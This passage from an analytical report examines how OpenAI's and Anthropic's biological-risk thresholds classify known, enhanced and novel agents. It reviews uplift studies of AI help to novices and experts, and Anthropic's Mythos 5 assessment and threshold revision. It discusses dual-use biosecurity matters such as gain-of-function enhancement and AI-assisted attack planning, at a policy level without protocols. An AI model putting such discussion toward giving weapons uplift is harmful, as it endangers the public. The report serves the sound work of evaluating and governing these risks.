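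### The five cases under OpenAI's and Anthropic's wording

For each agent, the table gives the threshold a model would reach if it helped the relevant user produce that agent today. The relevant user is a novice for the lower threshold and an expert team for the upper one.

| Agent | OpenAI | Anthropic | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poliovirus | Known: High | Non-novel: CB-1, if catastrophic | Vaccination may keep the harm too low |
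| 1918 influenza | Known: probably High | Non-novel: probably CB-1 | How much protection people have from later influenza strains |
| Horsepox | Known, but probably not harmful enough | Non-novel, but probably not harmful enough | The skill may carry over to smallpox |
| H5N1 that spreads through the air | High or Critical | CB-1 or CB-2 | Whether an enhanced agent is novel |
| AI-designed bacteriophages | Novel, but not a danger to people: neither | Novel, but not a danger to people: neither | The skill may carry over to human viruses |

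The two reconstructed viruses are known agents because both existed and scientists have described them, even though nobody could have collected them from nature. Requiring a "known threat" to exist somewhere now would put smallpox outside the novice tier if the last two stocks were destroyed, which can't be what anyone intends.

The wording of the thresholds fails for H5N1 altered to spread through the air. OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to a "novel threat vector", and "vector" could mean the organism or the way it reaches its victims. The altered virus is still H5N1, so the threat is known if "vector" means the organism, but novel if it means the route, because airborne spread was new. Anthropic's wording doesn't use "vector" but is also ambiguous, since a weapon made from an altered bird flu might or might not be a novel weapon.

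Outside AI, biosecurity specialists often call enhanced agents novel. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) says the greatest concern in this field is research that could create "novel viral strains" engineered to be more transmissible or lethal. Wain-Hobson calls the altered H5N1 a novel human pathogen. If treaty drafters adopted the companies' terms but used "novel" as biologists do, enhanced agents would belong to the expert tier. However, an AI company could reasonably reply that it never agreed to that definition.

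A second problem is that an agent stops being novel once research describing it is published. In 2010 nobody had described an H5N1 virus that could spread between ferrets through the air, so a model that helped an expert make one could fairly have been placed in the expert tier. The result was published in 2012, and a model that helped someone make the same virus today would arguably be helping with a known agent, even though the virus is no less dangerous. A treaty would need a fixed date for "known" for the same reason that it needs a fixed baseline for uplift. Otherwise each published advance would shrink the expert tier.

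Drafters could also leave enhanced agents out of both tiers by accident. If they limited the novice tier to agents on a published list and the expert tier to agents without a close precedent, an expert team that used a model to make a listed virus more contagious would trigger neither tier.

Leaving that gap would be a mistake, because enhancement may be the most realistic use of AI in this area for now. The War on the Rocks article argues that AI tools already outperform experts at some design tasks, which lets moderately skilled people change the properties of existing viruses. Some users have also sought help with enhancement. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted five potential cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Bettelheim and Owens report that two of them involved attempts to get help with gain-of-function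 research on dangerous viruses. Anthropic did not conclude from the cases that an attack was imminent, and the researchers' intentions are unclear.

### Is a novel agent worse than a known one?

The frameworks attach their strongest responses to the tier for novel agents. The usual reasoning is that society has vaccines, treatments and tests for many known agents, but none for an agent it has never seen. An attacker could also choose the properties of a designed agent, whereas natural selection did not optimise natural pathogens for killing people.

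This reasoning treats two senses of "novel" as one. An agent can be new to science, meaning nobody has described it, or new to people's immune systems, meaning few people have any protection. The size of an outbreak depends far more on how many people are protected than on whether scientists have described the agent. The virus that causes COVID-19 was new in both senses, so the difference was easy to miss.

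The same known virus can die out in one population and spread rapidly in another, depending on how many people are immune. Take a hypothetical virus that one infected person passes to five others when nobody is immune. If 85% of people are immune, only 15% of those five infections happen, so each case leads to 0.75 new ones (5 × 0.15) and the outbreak dies out. If only 20% are immune, each case leads to four new ones (5 × 0.8) and the outbreak grows rapidly.

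Immunity to smallpox has declined since eradication because countries stopped routine vaccination, and most people alive today have never had the vaccine. The U.S. Government observed in a footnote to its 2024 policy that pathogens with pandemic potential are often ones to which people have little or no existing immunity. Smallpox is a known agent under every framework, but it could still cause a pandemic.

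Known agents also have the advantage, for an attacker, of having already worked. Smallpox and 1918 influenza both spread across the world and killed enormous numbers of people. The designer of a new virus can only predict what it will do, and most of the AI-designed bacteriophages did not function at all. An attacker could not check how well a new virus spreads among people without releasing it.

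The obstacles to using particular known agents don't support a general rule that novel agents are worse. Several governments hold smallpox vaccine, doctors know what the disease looks like, and health services have stopped it before. War on the Rocks also describes smallpox as fiendishly difficult to recover in a laboratory. Many people probably have partial protection against a reconstructed 1918 virus, because its descendants circulated for decades and a related strain caused the 2009 pandemic. But these facts are specific to each agent, and a rule that sorts by novelty would put smallpox in the same tier as a toxin that could kill a few hundred people.

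It seems that the worst novel agents could be worse than any known one, but a typical novel agent would probably be less dangerous than smallpox. The frameworks partly account for this by adding a severity condition to their upper tiers, but they have no equivalent tier for a known agent that meets the same condition.

### Drawing the line by consequence

An alternative is to classify agents by how much harm they could do instead of by novelty. An upper tier might cover any biological agent that could cause harm comparable to COVID-19, whether someone obtained, reconstructed, enhanced or designed it. Smallpox and a contagious H5N1 would then probably both be in this tier, while horsepox and the bacteriophages would not. Publication would no longer move a virus down a tier.

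The United States has gone in this direction for research. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the July policy as replacing frameworks built around a limited list of pathogens with an approach centred on potential consequences. (This is a little unfair to the 2024 policy, whose stricter category already applied to any pathogen with the right properties. The list governed only the milder category.)

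The first difficulty is that "consequence" needs a minimum severity, and the U.S. Government sets a low one. Its definition of significant negative societal consequences includes a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses in an important farm commodity. That minimum may be reasonable for deciding which grants to refuse, but if a treaty used the same definition, a model that helped spread a crop disease could halt AI training worldwide.

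Predicting an agent's consequences before anyone has released it is much harder. Reviewers of the H5N1 studies had to judge from experiments on ferrets whether a virus would spread among people and how many it would kill. Some argued that the fatality rate among confirmed cases was misleading because mild infections had gone uncounted. No ethical experiment could settle the question, and after months of argument the review board split 12 to 6 on one paper.

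Differences in judgement can decide the result. Suppose two reviewers agree that an altered virus has a 10% chance of spreading among people, but one thinks it would kill 100,000 people if it did and the other thinks 100 million. Their expected death tolls are 10,000 and 10 million. If the threshold is one million expected deaths, the virus is far below it for one reviewer and far above it for the other, and neither has made an obvious mistake. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who favours stricter controls, sees this danger in the new American policy, whose implementation he thinks could range from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

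DNA suppliers face a smaller version of the same problem. They screen orders to avoid selling dangerous genetic material, traditionally by checking whether an order resembles something on an official list. US guidance in the Federal Register (2023) extended the concern to material that could contribute to disease even if it comes from no listed agent. A federal standard was due to change from screening by resemblance to screening by function on 13 October 2026. Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that, eleven days before that date, the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised for applying the standard. *Beyond Sequence Similarity* (Able, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026) supports screening by function, but lists a standard definition of "functions of concern" among the problems that remain open. The suppliers' problem is smaller because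 they have a particular sequence to examine, whereas someone testing an AI model has to consider every agent that the model might help to make.

This objection is serious, but it applies almost as strongly to the existing upper tiers. An evaluator who applies CB-2 already has to decide whether a weapon could rival COVID-19, and one who applies Critical has to decide whether a threat is "highly dangerous". Keeping the novelty condition still requires that prediction and adds a second question. A consequence test is easier to apply to known agents, because there is a historical record of their effects.

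Treaty drafters could use that record where it exists and rely on prediction only where it doesn't. They could list the known agents with demonstrated pandemic potential in an annex, including eradicated ones, and fix the date of the list. They could also add any agent altered to achieve outcomes like those in the American policy, if a reviewing body judged the likely harm to be comparable to that of COVID-19. The same harm test would apply to newly designed agents, so nobody would have to decide whether a virus that is 92% identical to another is novel.

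Such a list would go out of date, and governments would argue about what belongs on it. It would also change what the two tiers mean. A model that could help a novice reconstruct smallpox would trigger the upper response, although under both companies' current wording it reaches only the lower tier.

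## Do AI models help novices make known agents?

AI models help novices answer difficult questions about biology, but there is only weak evidence that they help novices do laboratory work. In the only large laboratory trial so far, which used models from mid-2025, novices with AI were no more likely to finish the work than novices without it. Leading companies still treat their models as having reached the novice tier because they cannot show otherwise.

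Researchers use three substitutes for making a dangerous agent: written attack plans that experts grade, difficult questions about biology, and laboratory work on something harmless. The results depend heavily on which one they use.

### Written plans

The earliest controlled studies showed little uplift. In a study published in 2024, RAND had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability, according to a summary in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). Among the 50 students in OpenAI's 2024 study, those who used GPT-4 scored only 0.25 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Both studies used models from 2023, so they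 are weak evidence about current ones.

Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025, had a different result. Participants who used the model without its safeguards scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. However, the groups were very small, and a higher score doesn't mean a proportionally higher chance of success. A plan with 100 essential steps fails whether 25 or 60 of them are right. In March 2025, Anthropic had reported that even the best plan from a trial of an earlier model contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

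In July 2026, Gupta and colleagues, a team mostly from Amazon, described a much larger planning study of an unreleased model. The study had 527 participants, 139 of them in biology, and also covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. The biology participants had taken at least one relevant university course but had not finished a biology degree. They planned an attack in the role of a lone person with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties.

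One group planned with a search engine, and another used the model from the start. A third wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with.

To count as "material uplift", an improvement had to be statistically significant and cover at least 10% of the grading scale. It also had to appear both in plans that participants wrote from scratch with the model and in plans they revised with it. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Biology showed the least uplift of the four areas. On the lowest of the experts' average estimates, the model-assisted biological plans had a 7% chance of releasing the agent and a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties.

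This is probably the best evidence from a planning study that a recent model gives novices little help, but the test for uplift is strict. It requires an increase of 10% of the scale, which for an estimated chance of success means 10 percentage points, so a model that more than tripled the chance, from 2% to 7%, would fail the test. It is also unclear why the test requires uplift in revised plans, since an attacker who starts with nothing needs help only with the first plan.

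### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit in Massachusetts, tested laboratory work directly in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Most were undergraduates, and half were in biological fields.

The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked, including AI summaries in search engines. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before the assignment, then had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions over eight weeks.

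The work resembled reconstructing a virus from its genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. Participants began with a preliminary exercise in measuring liquids. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus, and a fifth task was measuring RNA. Participants received goals but no instructions, and chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The people assessing the results didn't know who had used AI.

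Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person is no evidence that AI made novices worse, but it is also not the large benefit that many people expected.

There were some signs of a smaller benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant, but that comparison is less reliable because AI may have affected who kept attending. The AI group also got further with tasks that they didn't finish. On 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group.

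Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes the possibilities that AI has no effect and that it makes novices less likely to succeed. They put the probability of some benefit at 85.5%. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was about 1.3, which would raise the internet group's 6.6% success rate to about 9%.

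The trial was too small to detect a moderate benefit reliably. Hong and colleagues had planned it on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. A benefit of that size could matter a great deal if many people attempted the work.

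Specialists had also expected more from AI. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result. The median prediction across all 77 was that 27% would finish with AI and 12% without it. The virologists were the furthest off, with median predictions of 40% with AI and 30% without it.

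The result changed their views only slightly. Among those who answered again, the median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems about right, since the trial tested only part of what an attacker would have to do.

In some ways the trial was easier than making a weapon. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and they completed separate tasks instead of carrying out a whole project. They also didn't have to spread anything or avoid the police. In other ways it was harder. Participants had to work alone, could use AI only during sessions and had eight weeks, whereas a determined attacker could spend a year learning to use the models well. One of the trial's designers, in an account published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), thinks it is still unknown whether such trials overestimate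 or underestimate the real effect.

### Bad advice or unpractised hands?

One explanation for the low success rate is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by doing it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits this explanation. If a lack of practice was the whole problem, improving written advice might not help much.

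A reanalysis from November 2026 suggests that the advice was also at fault. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, describes how researchers from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviewed participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks. They concentrated on the DNA task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before doing any hands-on work. Choosing the pieces requires only analysis, so AI should have been good at it.

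In their final attempts, 29 people in the AI group used both the right pieces and a suitable method, so only they had a chance of succeeding. Of those 29, 12 (41%) completed the task. The original analysis counted 56 people as requesting the right materials. Because only 21% of the 56 succeeded, most of the failures seemed to have happened during the hands-on work. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones.

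The true rate for novices in general may be lower than 41%, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. But if all 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had received good advice and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task, roughly twice the actual number.

The DNA task was also the only one of the five that the internet group completed more often than the AI group, though the difference was slight. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. A novice is unlikely to notice that such an answer is wrong.

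Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. They expect a new trial could show more uplift. This seems likely for the DNA task but less clear for tasks where the main difficulty is handling cells or equipment. No one seems to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models.

### Novices at a computer

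Novices benefit much more from AI when all the work takes place on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of difficult biology problems to 57 people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Ten people without a scientific or technical background answered written questions over two months, alternating between AI and the internet alone. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer tasks, usually one each, with or without AI. The longest tasks had a 13-hour limit.

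AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues describe this as being "4.16 times more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of success rates. The gain is still large, and even the lower end of the interval around the odds ratio, 2.63, is well above 1, which would mean no effect.

On a test of practical virology troubleshooting, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. Expert virologists who didn't use AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four problem sets for which expert scores were available. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, so the comparison favors the novices.

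The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. On one set of molecular biology questions, the models averaged 49.2%, while novices with AI scored 25.3%. Much of the uplift may therefore have come from novices passing on some of the models' answers, in which case the scores would be poor evidence of what the novices had learned to do.

In one long virology task, AI made no clear difference. Novices scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without it. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this meant novices didn't need AI to find it. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result is hard to interpret, but it suggests that AI is less useful to a novice who already has the right source.

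### How can both results be right?

The laboratory trial and the computer study used many of the same models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The different results therefore probably come from differences between the tasks.

A test question identifies the problem, usually in an expert's words, and requires only an answer. In a laboratory, a novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it accurately, judge whether the advice makes sense and then carry it out. An AI model can therefore be excellent at answering well-written questions and still fail to help someone who doesn't know what to ask.

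When a project has several tasks, help with just one of them also has less effect on the chance of completing the project. Suppose a novice has a 60% chance of succeeding at the first task, 25% at the second and 40% at the third. The chance of completing all three is 6% (0.6 × 0.25 × 0.4). If AI raises the first figure to 75% and leaves the others unchanged, the chance of completing all three rises only to 7.5%. In a group of 77 people, that is about one extra success, too small a difference for a trial of that size to detect.

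By the same arithmetic, uplift could grow quickly. If a later model also raised the chance of success at the second task from 25% to 50%, the overall chance would double to 15%. Correct advice about choosing DNA might have an effect like this, because most people in the trial failed at the DNA task. Weak uplift from 2025 models is therefore not a good reason to expect weak uplift from the next few generations.

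### Why companies act as if models have reached the novice tier

Anthropic and OpenAI made their first decisions about the novice tier before the laboratory results were available. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4. It said it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold, as it had for earlier models. In July 2025, OpenAI also took a precautionary approach, treating ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology. It acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Active Site's participants were still working in the laboratory at the time.

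Google also increased its precautions in 2025 for this reason, according to Hindustan Times. The three companies reached this point in the same year largely because they lost their main argument for safety, which was that models that did worse than experts on biology tests were unlikely to replace an expert's help. By early 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, as METR notes. Companies can therefore no longer use test scores to rule out that a novice could make a virus with o3, though the scores don't prove that one could.

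Companies have continued to classify newer models this way. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in August 2025, and Anthropic places Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, at CB-1. A classification mainly determines which precautions the company applies, and a company can apply them because it is uncertain, so these classifications don't prove that AI can now guide a novice to a biological weapon.

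Three different claims are easy to confuse here:

- **The novice tier has been demonstrated.** Novices with the model succeed significantly more often than a control group at making a known agent, or at a realistic substitute for that work.
- **The novice tier cannot be ruled out.** The evidence leaves a serious possibility that the model gives novices this much help.
- **The model has been shown not to reach the novice tier.** The evidence is strong enough to exclude a significant benefit for anyone whom the threshold counts as a novice.

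No public study has shown that AI models help novices make known agents. Anthropic's planning trial and the computer study both found substantial uplift, but on written work. In the laboratory, the only significant gain in task completion was in growing cells, among people who attended regularly. Growing cells is a routine skill and far from sufficient to make a weapon.

Nor has anyone shown that current models fall short of the tier. The Active Site trial comes fairly close to showing this for the models of mid-2025, because it makes a very large benefit unlikely. But the upper end of its estimate for a typical task is a 2.6-fold benefit, which most people would call significant. The success rate is also uncertain, since 4 successes among 77 people means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 13%.

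The participants were also less capable than some of the people the thresholds cover. Anthropic's description of a novice includes someone with a science degree, and OpenAI's doesn't limit how many people work together. Gupta and colleagues excluded biology graduates from the biology part of their study, and Active Site admitted only people with almost no relevant laboratory experience and required them to work alone. Three biology graduates sharing a laboratory might gain considerably more from AI than any of these participants did.

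For now, developers can accurately say only that they can't rule out the novice tier. This is a low standard, since a developer that did no testing would meet it, so it should count only when there is some positive reason for concern. The companies had one in 2025, because their models were beating experts on troubleshooting tests. The standard makes sense for safeguards, which a company can relax if the danger turns out to be small, but whether it is enough to justify a training halt is a separate question.

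### What would settle it

Another laboratory trial could change this assessment, but it would need to be larger. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Active Site had. A trial the size of Active Site's would be enough only if the benefit were much bigger, such as the 15 percentage points that METR gives as an example of a policy-relevant result.

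Trials are also slow compared with AI development. Companies launched four leading models during the eight weeks of the Active Site trial, and the results came out six months after it ended. METR's paper suggests running a trial about every six months, and says that finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than the cost, which was $1.9 million for the Active Site trial. Even at that pace, the results would usually describe models that companies had already replaced.

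Parry and colleagues' forecasters don't expect a dramatic change soon. Their median prediction after seeing the Active Site result was that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These figures may be too low, since they predate the reanalysis that showed how many failures involved bad advice. When the forecasters considered a hypothetical trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the chance of a major outbreak roughly doubled, to 0.7%.

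## Do AI models help experts make novel or enhanced agents?

The strongest AI models of 2026 probably help experts, but the evidence comes almost entirely from written plans, computer tasks and specialists' opinions. In a June 2026 document, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it had not reached CB-2, Anthropic's expert tier. Whether both can be right depends on the wording of the threshold, which Anthropic had changed two weeks earlier.

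### Why nobody tests expert uplift directly

A grader can compare a plan for reconstructing a known virus with the published method, but no published method exists for an agent that nobody has made. The only sure way to check a plan for a new agent is to build and test it, which would mean making the weapon. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not check whether the biological designs Mythos 5 produced would work.

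Specialists are also scarce. Suppose that 300 people in the world have the expertise that CB-2 describes. The Active Site trial had 76 novices in its comparison group. A comparison group of the same size would need about a quarter of these specialists, and some of the others would have to grade the results.

Developers therefore rely on four substitutes:

- **Expert red-teaming.** Specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and rate what they receive. Their ratings show how good the advice looks to someone who knows the field, but not how well they would have done without it.
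- **Planning exercises.** Teams write a plan and other specialists grade it. With a control group, this measures uplift, but only on paper.
- **Design tasks with harmless molecules or viruses.** Developers can score these objectively against laboratory measurements, but each task covers only one step of a project.
- **Estimates of time saved.** These show how much a model speeds up work that a team could already do. They don't show whether the team could now do something that was previously beyond it.

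### Trials with trained biologists

OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4 included 50 biologists with doctorates as well as the 50 students. On a ten-point scale, experts who used the model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy than experts who didn't, while the gain for students was 0.25. Scores for completeness rose by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these gains was statistically significant, but they fit the idea that experts get more out of the same model.

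Later trials found larger effects. In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 with a virology trial and expert red-teaming, some of it with CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI. Biologists with doctorates who used the model scored almost twice as high on a virus reconstruction task as those with only the internet. In the trials for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, biologists with AI averaged 64% of the available marks and those without it averaged 37%, a significant difference, but graders didn't consider any of the plans fully viable.

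Reconstructing a virus means making a known agent, so a high score on such a task is evidence about experts working with known agents, which has no tier of its own. In 2025, the biologist Kevin Esvelt came closer to testing novelty by asking people with graduate training in biology to predict the consequences of mirror bacteria, which they hadn't studied. Those with AI did slightly worse than those without it, though the difference could have been due to chance. False answers from the models misled some of the people who used AI.

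No one seems to have published a controlled trial of trained biologists using AI in a laboratory. This is a serious gap, because results from novices may not apply to experts. Trained biologists already have the practical skills that many of Active Site's participants lacked, so good advice might help them more than it helps novices, or less if they already know most of it.

### The tests of Mythos 5

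Anthropic offers the underlying model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has classifiers that restrict its use for advanced biology, while vetted users can get Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions. Testers in the red-teaming and planning trials used an earlier version without safeguards.

Some of the strongest evidence that the model had reached CB-2 came from a harmless exercise in which Anthropic gave six two-person teams 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Each team paired a PhD biologist with an expert in using language models. Three teams had a plant disease specialist, and the other three had a general microbiologist. Two of the three generalist teams beat all the specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility.

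Anthropic takes this as a sign that access to the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That is possible, but every team had the model, so nobody knows how large the advantage would have been without it. With only six teams, the generalists could also have come out ahead by luck. (If all six teams were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five.)

Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. The teams took two days, which is about 36 times as fast. But planning is only part of a weapons project. If a hypothetical project took 500 working days, including 72.5 for planning, cutting the planning to two days would shorten the whole project by about 14%, but the team could have finished it without AI.

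The exercise on biological weapons gave weaker results. Five teams, each with a biologist, someone with operational expertise and a skilled AI user, planned attacks with catastrophic potential, but every plan had critical gaps. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least help in acquiring and producing the agent. Anthropic describes no control group, so the uplift is the teams' own impression.

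Red-teamers, including an outside panel from the consultancy Deloitte, found that the model made expert research faster and broader. Two biologists rated it at least equal to a knowledgeable specialist. The red-teamers also found that it tended to propose complicated designs instead of simpler ones that were more likely to work, and that its first plans were too optimistic. It often detected flaws in a request but carried it out anyway. Some of its errors would have been catastrophic for the project if nobody had caught them.

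The design tasks, which Anthropic ran with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, produced the clearest scores. In one, the model had to study measurements of unidentified RNA sequences and design better ones. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. On average, the model's designs scored above the 75th percentile of this group, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human design. In the other task, the model predicted which altered versions of a harmless virus's outer shell would assemble correctly, and it did better than every other model tested, but there were no human scores for comparison.

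Anthropic calls these skills necessary but insufficient for designing new biological sequences. That seems right, because each task had a single measurable goal, whereas a pathogen's danger depends on many properties, and improving one can make another worse.

### Why Anthropic decided against CB-2

Anthropic gives two main reasons for its decision. Mythos 5 reliably recombined and extended published knowledge but rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It also had poor strategic judgement, tending to accept whatever approach the user proposed and to overlook how errors build up over a long project. Anthropic adds that AI usually performs worse in real work than in tests, and that users need expertise in both biology and language models to get the best from the model.

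Anthropic nevertheless places Mythos 5 near the CB-2 threshold and thinks the model may already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas. It calls the judgement "much less clear and obvious" than for earlier models. It rates the catastrophic risk from novel weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model.

These reasons are plausible, but the threshold makes a negative finding much easier to defend than a positive one. An evaluator has to believe that a model can replace the specialist across the whole project, from designing the agent to spreading it, before finding that it has reached CB-2, so one weak step is enough for a negative finding. Since nobody can safely test the whole project, an evaluator can always point to a step that hasn't been proven.

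A lack of original ideas may also hinder enhancing a known pathogen less than designing a new one. Enhancement can draw on a large body of published research, and reviewers praised Mythos 5 for weighing possible modifications. The model may therefore be most useful for making enhanced agents, the kind that Anthropic's wording leaves unclear.

What the model can do without safeguards could matter in practice. Anthropic thinks that a highly capable state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting access to the unprotected model, for example by stealing its parameters. It doesn't believe that such states are currently prioritising this, but they may have a use for the model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes.

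Known cases of misuse provide little evidence of how much the strongest models would help such a programme. According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), the cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one involved a Fable or Mythos model, whose output someone illicitly used to train another model.

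### The same evidence under the February wording

Anthropic judged Mythos 5 under the May 2026 wording of CB-2. Under the February wording, the result would probably have been different.

| Condition | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| User | Threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing: probably met | A well-resourced team without a leading specialist: met |
| Help | Significant help: met, by Anthropic's own account | Replaces a world-leading specialist across the project: not met, except perhaps in a few areas |
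| Weapon | Damage far beyond that of COVID-19: unclear | Damage comparable to or worse than that of COVID-19: unclear |
| Verdict on Mythos 5 | Cannot be ruled out | Not reached, but close |

The February version of the expert tier required a model to "significantly help" threat actors, and in June Anthropic said that Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift" them. It is hard to see a difference between the two, so only the severity of the weapon is in doubt. Anthropic doesn't report whether the uplift extends to weapons far worse than COVID-19. The gaps in the teams' plans are weak evidence that it doesn't, because five teams worked on the problem only briefly. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4 at the novice tier, being unable to rule out that the model had reached the tier was enough. By that standard, Mythos 5 would have reached the February version of the expert tier.

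One objection is that Anthropic had already applied the February wording leniently. Mythos Preview was the first model it evaluated under the February policy, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of that assessment. Anthropic decided that the model fell short of CB-2, even though it could save experts a lot of time. Anthropic might have justified the same verdict on Mythos 5, but that would have been harder because it reported that Mythos 5 was significantly more capable than Mythos Preview in chemistry and biology.

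The March 2025 wording would have been even easier to meet, because it also counted substantial acceleration of existing weapons work. Anthropic believes Mythos 5 can probably accelerate expert teams working on novel biological weapons, so the model would probably have crossed that threshold too.

### Was the revision justified?

Anthropic said only that the May wording tracks the threat better, but there is a good case for it. Almost any capable research assistant helps experts significantly, so a threshold based on significant help would cover both a model that saves an expert a week of reading and one that makes a weapon possible. Replacing a scarce specialist is a clearer threshold.

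However, the added danger depends on how much a model raises a team's chance of success, regardless of how it does so. Suppose a model raises a hypothetical expert team's chance of making a pandemic agent from 10% to 20% by speeding up the team's work and catching mistakes. The added danger would be the same if the model had produced that increase by replacing a specialist, but only replacing a specialist counts towards CB-2.

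The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar criticism in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). He considers the replacement of experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one. He also expects AI companies to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to take precautions if a model stays below it but is obviously dangerous.

Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities even though the model had not reached CB-2, so the verdict made little difference to the release. It would matter much more under a treaty that halted training at the expert tier, because the halt might have started in June under the February wording but not under the May wording.

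No public evidence shows that Anthropic changed the threshold because it knew Mythos 5 was about to cross it. The timing raises that suspicion, since the company must have known a good deal about the model by late May, but a company trying to hide the problem would be unlikely to have published the sentence about significant uplift. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic repeated in its August 2026 Risk Report, a periodic assessment of the danger from all its models, that the models may provide significant uplift to relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold.

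### Later models and outside checks

Anthropic also treats two later models, Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and Opus 5.5, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The Opus 5 verdict is unsurprising, since Anthropic considers that model no more capable overall than Fable 5.

Mythos 5.1 is a more important case. Anthropic's *System Card* (1 September 2026) describes it as one of two versions of the company's most capable model yet, with better scientific reasoning than earlier models. Anthropic again decided it fell short of CB-2. An outside commentary, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees based on the public evidence but finds the testing too shallow for stronger models.

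The commentary mainly objects that the decision depends on the opinions of very few experts, possibly fewer than ten, with only three assessing help with chemical weapons. It also argues that the RNA task may understate what the model can do. The model was limited to about $50 worth of text at Anthropic's prices, while the people had two to three hours for work that would normally cost $150 to $250 an hour. The model might have scored better with a larger budget.

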